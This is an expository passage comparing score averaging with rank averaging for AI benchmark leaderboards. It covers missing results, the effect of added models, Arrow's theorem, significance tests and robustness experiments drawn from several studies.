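These experiments are good evidence against simply averaging whatever scores exist, but weaker evidence for ranks over scores, because only the rank-based method had a way of handling gaps. The benchmarks also mix measures such as accuracy and correlation, so a missing score can shift a score average a lot. The researchers showed that filling gaps with a mean or median score doesn't protect the score average when one task is on a different scale, but they did not test the rank-based method against scores adjusted for both scale and difficulty. Because the deletions were random, the experiments also can't show how either method would perform under selective reporting.

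### Comparing models only on shared tasks

Pairwise majority compares A with B only on the tasks both have taken, so it doesn't require filling in missing scores. Neither a hard task that only one of them took nor the strength of other entrants can distort the result. The method gives the right order in both earlier examples, with B beating A by two tasks to none in the first and A beating B by one to none in the second.

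In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues tested two methods of this kind, Copeland's method and minimax, which sorts models by their worst pairwise defeat. They randomly deleted up to 20% of the scores from three leaderboards, 100 times for each amount, and compared each method's top seven models with its top seven on the full data. For the score average, they filled each gap with a median.

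Copeland's method was more stable than the score average and the other methods tested on GLUE, with 30 systems, and on SuperGLUE, with 22. On VALUE, a video-and-language benchmark with only seven systems, Copeland's method and the score average did about equally well and minimax did worst. Rofin and colleagues explain that the systems on VALUE are so close that minimax gives them almost the same score, so one missing value can reorder them. The experiment did not include the Borda count, so it does not directly test the rank average.

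VALUE also has real gaps, since its human results cover only six of the eleven tasks. Copeland's method and minimax both rank humans first because people beat every system on most of those six. That ranking fairly summarizes the six tasks, but humans might not have led on the other five.

The weakness of pairwise comparison is that two models may share very few tasks. Himmi and colleagues give a margin of error for the share of comparisons that one system wins against another:

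margin = √(ln(1/δ) / (2z))

Here z is the number of comparisons between the two systems and δ is the accepted error rate. With δ = 0.01 and ten shared tasks, the margin is 0.48, so a system would have to win all ten to count as clearly better. With 500 comparisons, which require results on individual examples, the margin is 0.07. The formula holds for any distribution of results, so it is conservative, but it shows that a few shared tasks provide little evidence about a single pair.

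### Fitting strengths to sparse results

A method can also use indirect evidence. In the table with six models, A's only losses were to P and Q, which also beat B. A statistical ranking model that estimates every model's strength at once would therefore put A above B.

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, apply this idea to a pool of individual questions from many benchmarks. Each question yields a ranking of the models that answered it. They then fit the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each model i a positive strength γ(i). The probability that three models finish in the order A, B, C is:

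γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B) + γ(C)) × γ(B) / (γ(B) + γ(C))

The first factor is the chance that A comes first, and the second is the chance that B then beats C. The fitted strengths make all the observed rankings most probable. A model with no result on a question doesn't appear in the formula for that question, so nobody has to guess its place. This method can put all the models in one order only if results on shared questions link them, either directly or through other models.

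Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on four leaderboards by randomly deleting up to 99% of the results. The orderings stayed about as accurate with up to 95% of the results missing. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the order of the models' mean scores after rescaling, a standard they call imperfect but the only one available for real data.

They also compared the method with the Borda count, using Kendall's τ with the same mean-score ordering.

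| Leaderboard | Borda count | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| VHELM (image-reading models) | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| LMMs-Eval (image-reading models) | 0.08 | 0.64 |

The Borda count does badly on the last two, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as the more incomplete and mixed of the four. Unequal sets of entrants could explain much of this poor performance. But a low τ means disagreement with averaged scores, which may be distorted on an incomplete leaderboard, so the table doesn't show how often the Borda count put the worse of two models first.

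A simulation in the same paper avoids this problem, because the true order of its 100 artificial systems is known. The Plackett–Luce ordering had a τ of 0.99 with the true order when half of the measurements were missing, 0.95 when 95% were missing, and 0.89 when 99% were missing. The researchers drew the systems' scores from Gumbel distributions, which match the Plackett–Luce model's assumptions exactly, so real data could give worse results. The simulation did not include the score average or the Borda count.

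### Adjusting scores for the tasks a model took

Adjusting for unequal tasks doesn't require ranks. In a study published in October 2026, Hardy and colleagues did it with right-or-wrong results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL covers 54 models and nine benchmarks, but each benchmark has results for between 13 and 34 models. Only nine models have results on every benchmark, so excluding the rest would remove five sixths of the leaderboard.

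The statistical model splits the log-odds of success into separate effects for the benchmark, the task, the model, the scaffold and several combinations of these. A model's own effect is the part of its performance that persists across benchmarks and scaffolds. A model evaluated mostly on hard benchmarks isn't penalised, because the benchmark effects account for their difficulty.

Full data doesn't exist for HAL, so the researchers couldn't check its orderings against one from full data. They compared them with scores on four outside benchmarks instead, and the next table gives Kendall's τ for each comparison. For the two outside benchmarks that overlap with HAL, the researchers first removed the related HAL benchmark.

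| Outside benchmark | Models in common | HAL mean score | HAL fitted model effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |

The fitted effects agreed better than the mean scores with all four, with an average τ of 0.789 against 0.463. None of the four differences is statistically conclusive alone, because so few models are in common. A combined analysis of 52 outside results gave 0.632 against 0.430. Part of the gain may come from adjusting for scaffolds, which also differ between models on HAL, so the gain doesn't isolate the harm done by missing tasks.

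The study shows that a score-based leaderboard can handle a very incomplete table if it adjusts for which tasks each model was tested on, but the study did not test rank averages. Like the fill-in method and Plackett–Luce, this adjustment treats a missing result as no evidence either way. Hardy and colleagues warn that pooling results does not by itself correct for selective reporting, so a developer can still make a model look better than it is by hiding its failures.

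## Can adding or removing another model reorder the leaders?

Adding or removing a model doesn't reorder the others under score averaging, because each model's average uses only its own scores. It can change their average ranks, because a model's rank on each task depends on which other models are included.

Under score averaging, adding or removing another model can reorder the leaders only if the organisers rescale the scores using the other models' results. Suppose A scores 80 and 50 on two tasks, B scores 71 and 60, and C scores 60 and 40. B has the higher score average, 65.5 against 65. Min-max scaling also puts B ahead, by 0.775 to 0.75. Then a fourth model enters with scores of 55 and 0. It comes last on both tasks, but it widens the range on the second task from 20 points to 60, so B's advantage there counts for a third as much. A now leads by 0.917 to 0.82. Standardising the scores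 can also reorder the leaders this way, but scaling them by fixed reference points can't.

### When a new model changes a gap in ranks

On any one task, the number of places between A and B is one more than the number of models that finish between them. A new model N therefore changes the gap only on tasks where it finishes between the two. Let A lead B by D places in total over all tasks. Let u be the number of tasks on which the order is A, N, B, and v the number on which it is B, N, A. Without ties:

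A's new total lead = D + u − v

Suppose A leads B by D in average rank. Adding a newcomer puts B ahead if v − u is greater than D, where v is the share of tasks on which the newcomer ranks below B but above A, and u is the share on which it ranks below A but above B. A newcomer that loses to both models on every task, or beats both on every task, doesn't affect their order. If A beats B on every task, v is 0 and no newcomer can put B ahead. One newcomer can change the gap between two average ranks by at most one place, which matters mostly when the two models are already close. Several newcomers with similar strengths can change it much more.

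Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. The table lists the models on each task from best to worst.

| | Tasks 1–4 | Tasks 5–7 | Tasks 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| With model 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 tie at 10 wins each when only three models are compared. Model 1 beats both opponents on tasks 1–4 and one opponent on tasks 8–9, while model 2 beats one opponent on tasks 1–4 and both on tasks 5–7. Adding model 4 breaks the tie, even though models 1, 2 and 3 keep the same order among themselves on every task.

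| Model | Wins among three | Rank average | Wins among four | Rank average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.89 | 16 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.89 | 19 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.22 | 9 | 3.00 |
| 4 | – | – | 10 | 2.89 |

(The paper prints a win rate of 17/36 for model 1, but counting the wins gives 16/36. Model 2 comes first either way.)

Model 4 finishes directly below model 2 on all nine tasks, so model 2 gains nine wins. Model 1 gains only six, because model 4 beats it on tasks 5–7. If model 4 had instead finished directly below model 1 on every task, model 1 would have led by 19 wins to 13. Either tied model's developer could therefore have taken first place alone by also submitting a slightly weaker version of its own model.

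### How weaker siblings help a model

Perlitz and colleagues found a similar case on HELM, where the top two models, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, switch places depending on whether the table includes Cohere Medium, a weaker relative of Cohere XXL. They expect such cases to be common, because developers often release a new model in several sizes. These versions tend to have similar strengths, so the largest gets a win over each smaller version on every task, while its rivals get only some of those wins.

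They illustrate this with two models and three tasks. Model X scores 10, 10 and 10, and model Y scores 12, 12 and 8. Siblings of X that score 9 on every task then join the leaderboard.

| Siblings of X | X's mean win rate | Y's mean win rate | X's score average | Y's score average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 10 | 10.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 10 | 10.67 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 10 | 10.67 |
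| 5 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 10 | 10.67 |

Each sibling finishes between X and Y on the third task, so it adds one place to X's advantage there. More generally, if X beats Y on b tasks but trails by D places in total, adding k siblings that finish directly below X on every task puts X ahead when k × b is greater than D. A developer could therefore push a model up the leaderboard by entering many near-copies, each with one more wrong answer per task. Perlitz and colleagues mention this possibility but don't expect anyone to do it on purpose. A much smaller sibling that loses to both X and Y on every task wouldn't help X.

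Leaderboards built from direct comparisons can have the same problem. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses in head-to-head contests. Claude 3 Sonnet ranked two places higher when the other Claude models were included, and one Gemma model gained two places when the other Gemma models were included. Including a single other model was enough to lift 42% of models by at least one place. Removing a model also removes its contests, so some of the movement could come from having less data. Removing the same number of contests at random accounted for only part of the movement.

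An added model can reorder the leaders even if it isn't related to any of them. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on each of MMLU's 57 subjects by accuracy, speed and length of output, then averaged the three ranks. Adding one model to the 15 most accurate reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15 on 44 of the subjects. On high-school world history, the added model was a Llama-2 model that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Reversals are probably more common here than on a benchmark with dozens of similar tasks, because these averages cover only three criteria and speed often conflicts with accuracy.

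HELM's ranking was more robust to some other changes. Perlitz and colleagues found that a tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking as the full set. But the ranking became unreliable when they redrew the 16 scenarios, the groups of test data that count as tasks in HELM's win rate. When they counted the 40 data sets inside those scenarios separately, the chance that the top two models would switch places fell from 22% to 14%. These results are all for the mean win rate, so they don't show whether the score average would have depended less on the choice of scenarios.

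### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A different way of combining the rankings might seem to solve the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule based on rankings has to give up at least one of a few reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks. No rule that uses only the rankings on each task can satisfy all four of these conditions:

1. No dictator: no single task decides the order of every pair of models regardless of the other tasks.
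2. Pareto efficiency: if A beats B on every task, A places above B.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B depends only on which of them does better on each task.
4. Universality: the rule produces an ordering for every possible set of rankings, with at least three models and three tasks.

A leaderboard that copies one task's ranking has a dictator, and one that sorts models by name violates Pareto efficiency. The rank average violates independence. Pairwise majority satisfies it but doesn't always produce an ordering. In the nine-task example with three models, model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four. These results form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, so any ordering of the three models contradicts at least one result.

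The proof uses the same circular pattern. Call a group of tasks decisive if, whenever all the tasks in it rank one model above another, the leaderboard does too. By Pareto efficiency, the set of all tasks is decisive. Now split any decisive group into two parts, and consider this case:

- tasks in the first part rank the models x, y, z
- tasks in the second part rank them z, x, y
- all other tasks rank them y, z, x

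Every task in the group ranks x above y, so the leaderboard must too. If the leaderboard also ranks x above z, it agrees with the first part on x and z, and every other task has the opposite order. Otherwise, z is at least level with x and therefore above y, so the leaderboard agrees with the second part on z and y, and every other task has the opposite order. By independence, the same result must hold however the tasks rank the third model, and a further step extends it to every pair of models. One of the two parts is therefore decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive task, which is a dictator.

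The theorem doesn't cover score averaging, which uses more than rankings. Adding models can't change the order of the existing ones under score averaging, but the method still fails the third condition as stated, because B can overtake A when A's margin on one task shrinks, even if each model still wins the same tasks.

The theorem also leaves open how often a rule will fail in practice, since it shows only that the rule fails on some possible set of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues point out that a real benchmark produces only some of the possible sets, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. If the tasks mostly rank the models the same way, the sets that make the rule fail may never arise.

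### Searching for the worst case

Zhang and Hardt went on to measure how much irrelevant changes can reorder real leaderboards.

For score averages, they varied the amount of random labelling on each task. If a share α(t) of the answers on task t stays correct, the expected score of model i becomes:

α(t) × s(i, t) + (1 − α(t)) × p(t)

Here p(t) is the score on the questions with random labels. It is the same for every model, so it does not affect the order, and the leaderboard sorts models by the sum of α(t) × s(i, t). Searching for the most disruptive label noise therefore means searching for the most disruptive task weights. The search could weight one task a hundred or more times as heavily as another.

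For win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models on each leaderboard by their results against one another, then searched the remaining models for the group whose addition would reverse the most pairs. Both searches are approximate, so the true worst cases may be worse than the ones they found.

The next table shows some of their results converted to Kendall's τ, as defined earlier. OpenLLM is a six-task version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and HEIM tests models that generate images from text. The HEIM row uses HEIM's automatic ratings of aesthetics.

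| Benchmark | What the search varied | Models in the comparison | Share of pairs reversed | Kendall's τ | Largest rank change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | Label noise | 100 | 0.54 | −0.08 | 85 places |
| GLUE | Label noise | 87 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 62 places |
| SuperGLUE | Label noise | 28 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 9 places |
| HEIM | Added models | About 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 places |

On OpenLLM, the most disruptive weights produced an ordering almost unrelated to the original. The HEIM figure is much less certain because the top fifth of HEIM's 26 models contains only about five, which form ten pairs. Four of those pairs changed order, and one more or one fewer would have moved τ by 0.2.

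These values of τ don't show which method is steadier, because each search tested one method with a disturbance that would not change the other method's expected ordering.

Both disturbances are also extreme. The label-noise search could make 99% of a task's answers random, which nearly removes the task from the average. When at least half of the answers had to stay correct, the share of reversed pairs on OpenLLM fell from 0.54 to 0.13 (τ = 0.74), though one model still moved about 45 places. Similarly, nobody selects the new models on a real leaderboard to cause as many reversals as possible.

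The study gives better evidence about which benchmarks are fragile. Zhang and Hardt measured how much each benchmark's tasks disagree, from 0 if they all rank the models identically to 1 if the rankings look random. OpenLLM scored 0.82, GLUE 0.16 and SuperGLUE 0.13. Benchmarks with more disagreement tended to have a larger share of reversed pairs, with a correlation of 0.96 for score averages and 0.61 for win rates. These correlations may have been raised by the artificial benchmarks in the plots, which had either no disagreement or random rankings.

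We should expect this link because if A beats B on every task, A stays ahead in the score average under any positive weights and in the rank average whichever models are added. Changing the weights or adding a model can reverse a pair only if each model in the pair wins at least one task, and there are more such pairs when the tasks disagree more.

### Significance tests on average ranks

The choice of models can also affect whether a difference between two of them counts as statistically significant. Demšar recommended Friedman's test, then further tests to find which algorithms differ. A common follow-up test divides the gap between two rank averages by √(M(M + 1)/(6T)), the standard error derived earlier for equally good models. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, advise against this test because its result for two algorithms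 depends on the others in the experiment.

In Benavoli and colleagues' first example, algorithm A scores 50 on ten data sets and 80 on ten others, and B does the opposite. Both average 65 and win ten data sets each, so a test on these two alone finds no difference. The example then adds three algorithms that all finish between A and B on the ten data sets where B wins, and never between them where A wins. B now finishes four places ahead of A when it wins but only one place behind when it loses. B's average rank is 2.5 and A's is 4.0, and the gap of 1.5 exceeds the significance threshold of 1.4.

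When ranks are averaged, researchers can easily reorder the leaders by accident, because they often compare a new algorithm and several weaker variations of it with an existing rival. If k variations also beat the rival wherever the new algorithm does, each of those wins puts the new algorithm k + 1 places ahead of the rival. When the rival beats the new algorithm and all its variations, it finishes only one place ahead of the new algorithm.

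Including other models can also make a test miss a real difference. In a second example, B is better than A by 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, and the experiment includes three much stronger algorithms. With 20 data sets, a sign test, which counts only the wins between A and B, detects the difference 94% of the time, while the test on average ranks detects it 4.6% of the time. The strong algorithms never finish between A and B, so they don't widen the gap between their average ranks. But the standard error is calculated as if all five algorithms were equally good, which makes the threshold for detecting a difference √5 times as high as it would be for two.

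Benavoli and colleagues found the same inconsistency with seven real classifiers on 54 data sets. They compared naive Bayes with hidden naive Bayes alongside every possible pair of the other five. The difference was significant with only seven of the ten pairs. The Wilcoxon test, which uses only the two classifiers' own scores, gave a p-value of 0.0002 whatever the other classifiers were. Benavoli and colleagues recommend this test or the sign test, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

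### Fixing the set of models

The dependence of average ranks on other models causes no instability if the set of models stays fixed. Retesting the same ten models, for example, changes their scores but not the set, so only measurement noise can reorder them. The dependence therefore doesn't change how the two averages compare under noise. It matters mainly for public leaderboards that keep accepting new models, and HELM's developers later gave it as one reason for moving from mean win rate to mean score.

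A growing leaderboard could also compare every model with a fixed panel of opponents. Each model's win rate would then depend only on its own scores and the panel's, so adding a model couldn't reorder the others. Once most new models beat every panel member, their win rates would all be close to 1, and the panel would need replacing.

The influence of other models is partly useful, because it gives ranks some information about margins. But that information is unreliable when many of the models between A and B are closely related and have almost the same scores, because even a small margin can then span many places.

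Pairwise majority orders any two models independently of the rest, but it can produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues found that cycles were common when the criteria conflicted. They searched over different sets of three metrics, including accuracy, speed and output length, and found at least one cycle on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one.

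They also tested many small groups of models and metrics, and pairwise majority gave a consistent ordering in 93.7% of cases, against 66.6% for random rankings. With three measures of accuracy, there were no cycles. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the ordering was consistent in only 80.8% of cases. Consistency also fell as the number of models grew. For three metrics, it was 98.3% with three models and 80.0% with nine.

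Some kinds of disagreement between metrics can't cause cycles. For example, rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that, for every metric, models rank lower the further they are from its top model in either direction. Model size could provide such a line if the smallest model ranks first on speed and a larger one ranks first on accuracy. With single-peaked rankings, an odd number of metrics and no ties, pairwise majority always gives a consistent ordering. On a question set about human ageing, three GPT models each ranked first on one of accuracy, speed and output length, but the rankings were single-peaked and the majority results formed a clear order.

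These experiments use metrics as voters, so they don't show how often cycles occur across a benchmark's tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* uses tasks as voters and reports that on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, one model beat every other model by pairwise majority. First place was therefore clear, though there could still be cycles among the lower-ranked models.

Copeland's method always gives an ordering, possibly with ties, but its count of majority wins and losses again depends on which other models are included. In Zhang and Hardt's example, the three original models each have one win and one loss, so they tie. Model 4 loses to models 1 and 2 but beats model 3 by seven tasks to two. Adding it to the leaderboard leaves models 1 and 2 tied for first, ahead of model 3.

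## What did experiments that compared the two methods find?

Few researchers have altered a table of results and measured how much the leaderboard order changed under each method. The closest comparisons come from language benchmarks, models that fill gaps in databases of facts, and competitions in medical image analysis. Their results differ on which method is more stable, mainly because the researchers altered different things and used scores on different scales.

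### Reversed tasks in a simulation

Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks, with 20 test items per task. System n's score on an item is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, centred on φ × n. Neighbouring systems are therefore φ apart on every task, and the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 1.28. The systems are almost equal when φ is near 0 and clearly separated when φ is 1, its largest value.

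The researchers then corrupted some of the tasks by centring system n's scores on −n, which reverses the true order. They compared three leaderboards:

- The mean sorts the systems by their average score over all 400 items.
- One-level Borda ranks the systems on each item and adds up the 400 ranks.
- Two-level Borda combines the 20 item rankings within each task into one task ranking, then adds up the 20 task ranks. It is the closest of the rank-based methods to an ordinary rank average.

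The error is the share of pairs whose order differs from the true order. This table gives the number of corrupted tasks that pushed the error above 0.75, for three settings of φ.

| | Least separated systems | Middle setting | Most separated systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| One-level Borda | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Two-level Borda | 10 | 11 | 11 |

An error of 0.75 corresponds to a τ of −0.5, which means most pairs on the leaderboard are in reversed order. The mean reaches this error when a quarter of the tasks or fewer are wrong, while two-level Borda doesn't reach it until half are wrong.

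Most of this difference comes from the width of the gaps on the corrupted tasks. Neighbouring systems are φ apart on a clean task but a full point apart on a corrupted one. With c corrupted tasks, a system's expected lead over the next one down, summed over the tasks, is:

(20 − c) × φ − c

The lead turns negative when c exceeds 20φ/(1 + φ). An average over 400 items has little noise, so the order flips almost as soon as c passes this limit. For φ = 0.06, 0.12 and 0.3, the limits are 1.1, 2.1 and 4.6. Rounded up, they match the reported 2, 3 and 5. If the settings were close to these values of φ, the gaps on a corrupted task were between 3 and 17 times as wide as on a clean one.

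If the corrupted tasks had also separated neighbours by φ, the mean would have held until half the tasks were corrupted, much like two-level Borda. With gaps of 2 points on the clean tasks and 1 point on the corrupted ones, the mean would have held up to a limit of 13.3 corrupted tasks, which is higher than Borda's. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a wrong task with wide gaps damages a score average more than a rank average, but not that averaging ranks is more robust to wrong tasks when all tasks have similar gaps.

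One-level Borda falls in between because ranking single items does not fully equalise the tasks' influence. At φ = 0.06, the better of two neighbouring systems wins only 51.5% of the items on a clean task, but the worse one wins 73% on a corrupted task. Noise blurs the correct rankings much more than the reversed ones. Comparing the expected ranks of the best and worst systems gives limits of 4.6, 6.9 and 9.0 corrupted tasks for the same three values of φ, again just below the reported 5, 7 and 10. Two-level Borda first averages out much of the noise within each task, so clean and corrupted tasks have nearly equal influence.

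Reversed tasks are also very different from ordinary measurement noise. Without corruption, the two methods would perform almost equally well in the simulation. At φ = 0.06, the mean would put two neighbours in the wrong order about 25% of the time. For Gumbel noise and 20 closely matched systems, the efficiency formula for ranks gives 1.17, so one-level Borda would still get the order wrong about 24% of the time.

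In a second test, Colombo and colleagues multiplied the scores on one task by a growing factor. The rankings stayed the same, while the error of the mean passed 0.9 at a factor of 2, or at a factor of 7 for larger φ. The stretched task was presumably a reversed one, because a correctly ordered task would still favour the right order after stretching and so could not have this effect. A reversed task outweighs 19 clean ones when the factor is greater than 19φ, which is 1.1 for φ = 0.06 and 5.7 for φ = 0.3, in line with the reported factors. If the task was reversed, the second test measures the same weakness as the first, but with one very wide task instead of several moderately wide ones.

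### Removing tasks from real leaderboards

Colombo and colleagues also used published results from GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME. They drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ordered the systems by mean and by Borda count, and compared each order with the one the same method gives on all the tasks. They repeated this 100 times for each subset size. On all three benchmarks, the Borda order stayed closer to its all-task order than the mean order did to its own, most visibly when between a quarter and three quarters of the tasks remained.

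Comparing each method with itself favours any method that spreads its weight evenly. The simplest case is a benchmark with uncorrelated tasks. The correlation between the systems' averages on a subset and on the full benchmark is then:

correlation = √(share of the total variance that comes from the tasks in the subset)

Suppose we keep four of nine tasks. If all nine have the same spread, the correlation is always √(4/9), or 0.67. If one task instead has five times the spread of the others, its variance is 25 when each of theirs is 1. The correlation is then √(28/33) = 0.92 for subsets that include the wide task and √(4/33) = 0.35 for those that leave it out. Four-ninths of the subsets include it, so the average is 0.60.

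The subset keeps 4/9 of the variance on average in both cases. But the square root of that share rises more slowly as the share grows, so subsets with a large share gain less agreement than subsets with a small share lose. Equal spreads therefore give the highest average agreement when tasks are uncorrelated.

Converting scores to ranks gives every task the same spread, but so does standardising the scores, which Colombo and colleagues did not test. Their benchmarks mix measures on different scales, so unequal spreads could explain much of Borda's advantage. The experiment supports weighting tasks equally when a benchmark may lose or gain tasks, but it does not show whether discarding the margins within each task also helps.

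A method can also agree well with itself and still summarise the tasks badly. The researchers provide a partial check by counting how many pairs each full leaderboard orders differently from the separate task rankings. As a share of all pairs, averaged over the tasks, the disagreement is:

| Benchmark | Borda order | Mean order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 14.5% | 14.7% | 50% |
| SuperGLUE | 16.3% | 17.1% | 50% |
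| XTREME | 11.7% | 12.1% | 48% |

Borda does slightly better, as expected on a measure that counts only orderings. The gaps are small because the two methods produce similar leaderboards, with a τ of 0.92 on GLUE, 0.91 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 on XTREME. On each benchmark, both methods rank the same system first. The larger differences are further down. On XTREME, for example, PolyGlot is third by mean score and sixth by Borda count.

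The methods differed far more on nine datasets for judging machine-written text. In these datasets, the columns of the table are quality measures instead of tasks, and each system has a score on every test item. When the researchers removed some of the measures, the rankings from both Borda methods again changed less than the ranking from the mean. But each of the three methods picked a different winner on eight of the nine datasets.

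The two Borda methods produced quite different rankings, with a τ between −0.08 and 0.28. On all nine datasets, the two-level Borda ranking was closer to the ranking by mean than to the one-level Borda ranking. Choosing whether to rank on single test items or whole columns can therefore matter more than choosing whether to use ranks.

### Random noise in benchmarks for knowledge graphs

*When Metrics Disagree* (Gul and Bhat, 2026) compared seven rules for combining several metrics into one ranking of knowledge graph completion models. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Paris, capital of, France", and completion models guess the missing part of a link. Their benchmarks report several metrics for each model, including the average position of the right answer in the model's list of guesses and Hits@10, the share of questions for which the right answer is among the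 first ten guesses.

The robustness test multiplied every metric value by an independent random factor, with 1,000 runs at each of four noise levels (5%, 10%, 20% and 30%). It compared each rule's noisy order with its noise-free order, using a measure that combined correlations between the two orders with the average number of places that models moved. The next table shows the results on five datasets for 20 models that predict the last part of a link.

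| Rule | How it combines the metrics | Steadiness under noise |
|---|---|---|
| MOORA | Divides each metric by its overall size and adds the results | Top three |
| TOPSIS | Divides in the same way, then measures the distance to the best and worst values | Top three |
| EDAS | Measures how far a value is above or below the metric's average, as a share of that average | Top three |
| WASPAS | Divides by the best value, then mixes a sum with a product | Middle |
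| Z-score | Standardises each metric and takes the average | Middle |
| Borda count | Ranks the models on each metric and adds the ranks | Sixth |
| VIKOR | Scales each metric to its range, then mixes the average shortfall with the worst one | Seventh |

Only one of the six score-based rules did worse than Borda. For 12 models that predict the relation between two things, TOPSIS and MOORA were again the most stable, and VIKOR was again the least stable.

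The type of noise probably explains much of this result. Multiplying by a random factor gives every metric the same relative error, so the metrics that withstand it best are those on which the models differ most relative to the average. In Gul and Bhat's figures, averaged over the five datasets, the standard deviation across models is about 37% of the mean for the position metric (after they rescale it so that higher is better). For Hits@10 it is about 12%, and the best six models score between 0.711 and 0.723. Noise of 10% is therefore small compared with the spread on the position metric, but nearly as large as the spread on Hits@10.

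Borda gives both metrics the same spread of ranks, so the noisy order on Hits@10 counts as much as the more reliable order on position. Standardising does the same with scores. MOORA, TOPSIS and EDAS divide each metric by its size rather than its spread, which gives the position metric about three times the influence of Hits@10, a better weighting for this kind of noise.

The same weights are a weakness when a metric is removed. Gul and Bhat removed each metric in turn and compared the new order with the old one. This table gives Kendall's τ between the two orders for five of the rules.

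| | MOORA | TOPSIS | EDAS | Z-score | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the position metric | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Average over the four removals | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Borda was the most stable of the seven rules when the position metric was missing, and second to the Z-score on average. The Z-score keeps the margins between scores but gives every metric the same spread, so its lead is consistent with the idea that weighting metrics evenly does more than using ranks to keep the order stable when a metric is missing.

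Gul and Bhat also compared each rule's ranking with data the rule hadn't used, rather than with another ranking from the same rule. They left out one dataset, ordered the models by their results on the others, and checked how well this order matched the metrics on the missing dataset. The average τ was 0.44 for EDAS and MOORA, 0.43 for the Z-score and 0.38 for Borda. The 95% intervals for the rules' overall scores overlap, so this is only weak evidence in favour of scores.

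The study is a limited guide to benchmark leaderboards because it combines metrics instead of tasks, and all the metrics come from the same lists of guesses. In a real re-test, a lucky run would improve all of a model's metrics together, but the simulated noise affected each metric separately. The study also did not include a plain score average, which would make little sense here because positions can run into the thousands while Hits@10 can't exceed 1.

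Some of the supplementary figures are also inconsistent. In one table, WASPAS has a τ of 1.000 after a metric is removed, which means the order did not change, but also an average move of 2.9 places. That table covers metric removal, not noise, but the inconsistency is a reason to trust the broad pattern more than any single figure.

### Redrawing test cases in medical competitions

In many medical imaging competitions, teams submit programs that outline an organ or tumour on a set of scans. Each scan is a test case, and the outlines are often scored with the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1. Organisers can average each team's scores over the scans and then rank the teams ("aggregate then rank"), or rank the teams on every scan and then average those ranks ("rank then aggregate").

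The second scheme assigns ranks on each test case rather than on each task. A language benchmark would have to rank all its models on every question to do the same. The calculation has the same form as averaging ranks over tasks, with scans in place of tasks, but every scan is scored with the same metric on the same scale. Redrawing the scans is therefore most like redrawing the tasks of a benchmark whose tasks all use similar scores.

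Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, collected detailed results from competitions held in 2015, covering 56 tasks with at least three competing programs each. For every task, they drew 1,000 new sets of scans from the original set, with repeats allowed, so that each new set contained about 63% of the original scans. They counted how often the original winner won again under each method, using the same 1,000 sets for both, and compared the two counts across tasks with a Wilcoxon test.

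Averaging the Dice scores before ranking was significantly more robust than ranking first, and using the mean was significantly more robust than using the median. Both results favour the method that uses more information about how far apart the scores are, even though a few badly failed outlines could in principle distort a mean.

These results favor the opposite method from Colombo and colleagues' task-removal experiments, plausibly because the scales differ. With one metric between 0 and 1, no column is on a much larger scale than the rest, so averaging scores avoids its main weakness. Averaging ranks still discards the margins between competitors, and this loses the most information when there are few of them. Maier-Hein and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their significance test measured how consistently one scheme beat the other across tasks, so it doesn't show that the advantage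 was large or held for every task.

Averaging scores before ranking was more stable, but first place was still unstable in most tasks. It was stable in only 21% of tasks when the organisers averaged Dice scores, and in 11% and 9% for two versions of the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are at their worst point. In one task, 67% of the losing teams could have come first, depending on which single scan was left out.

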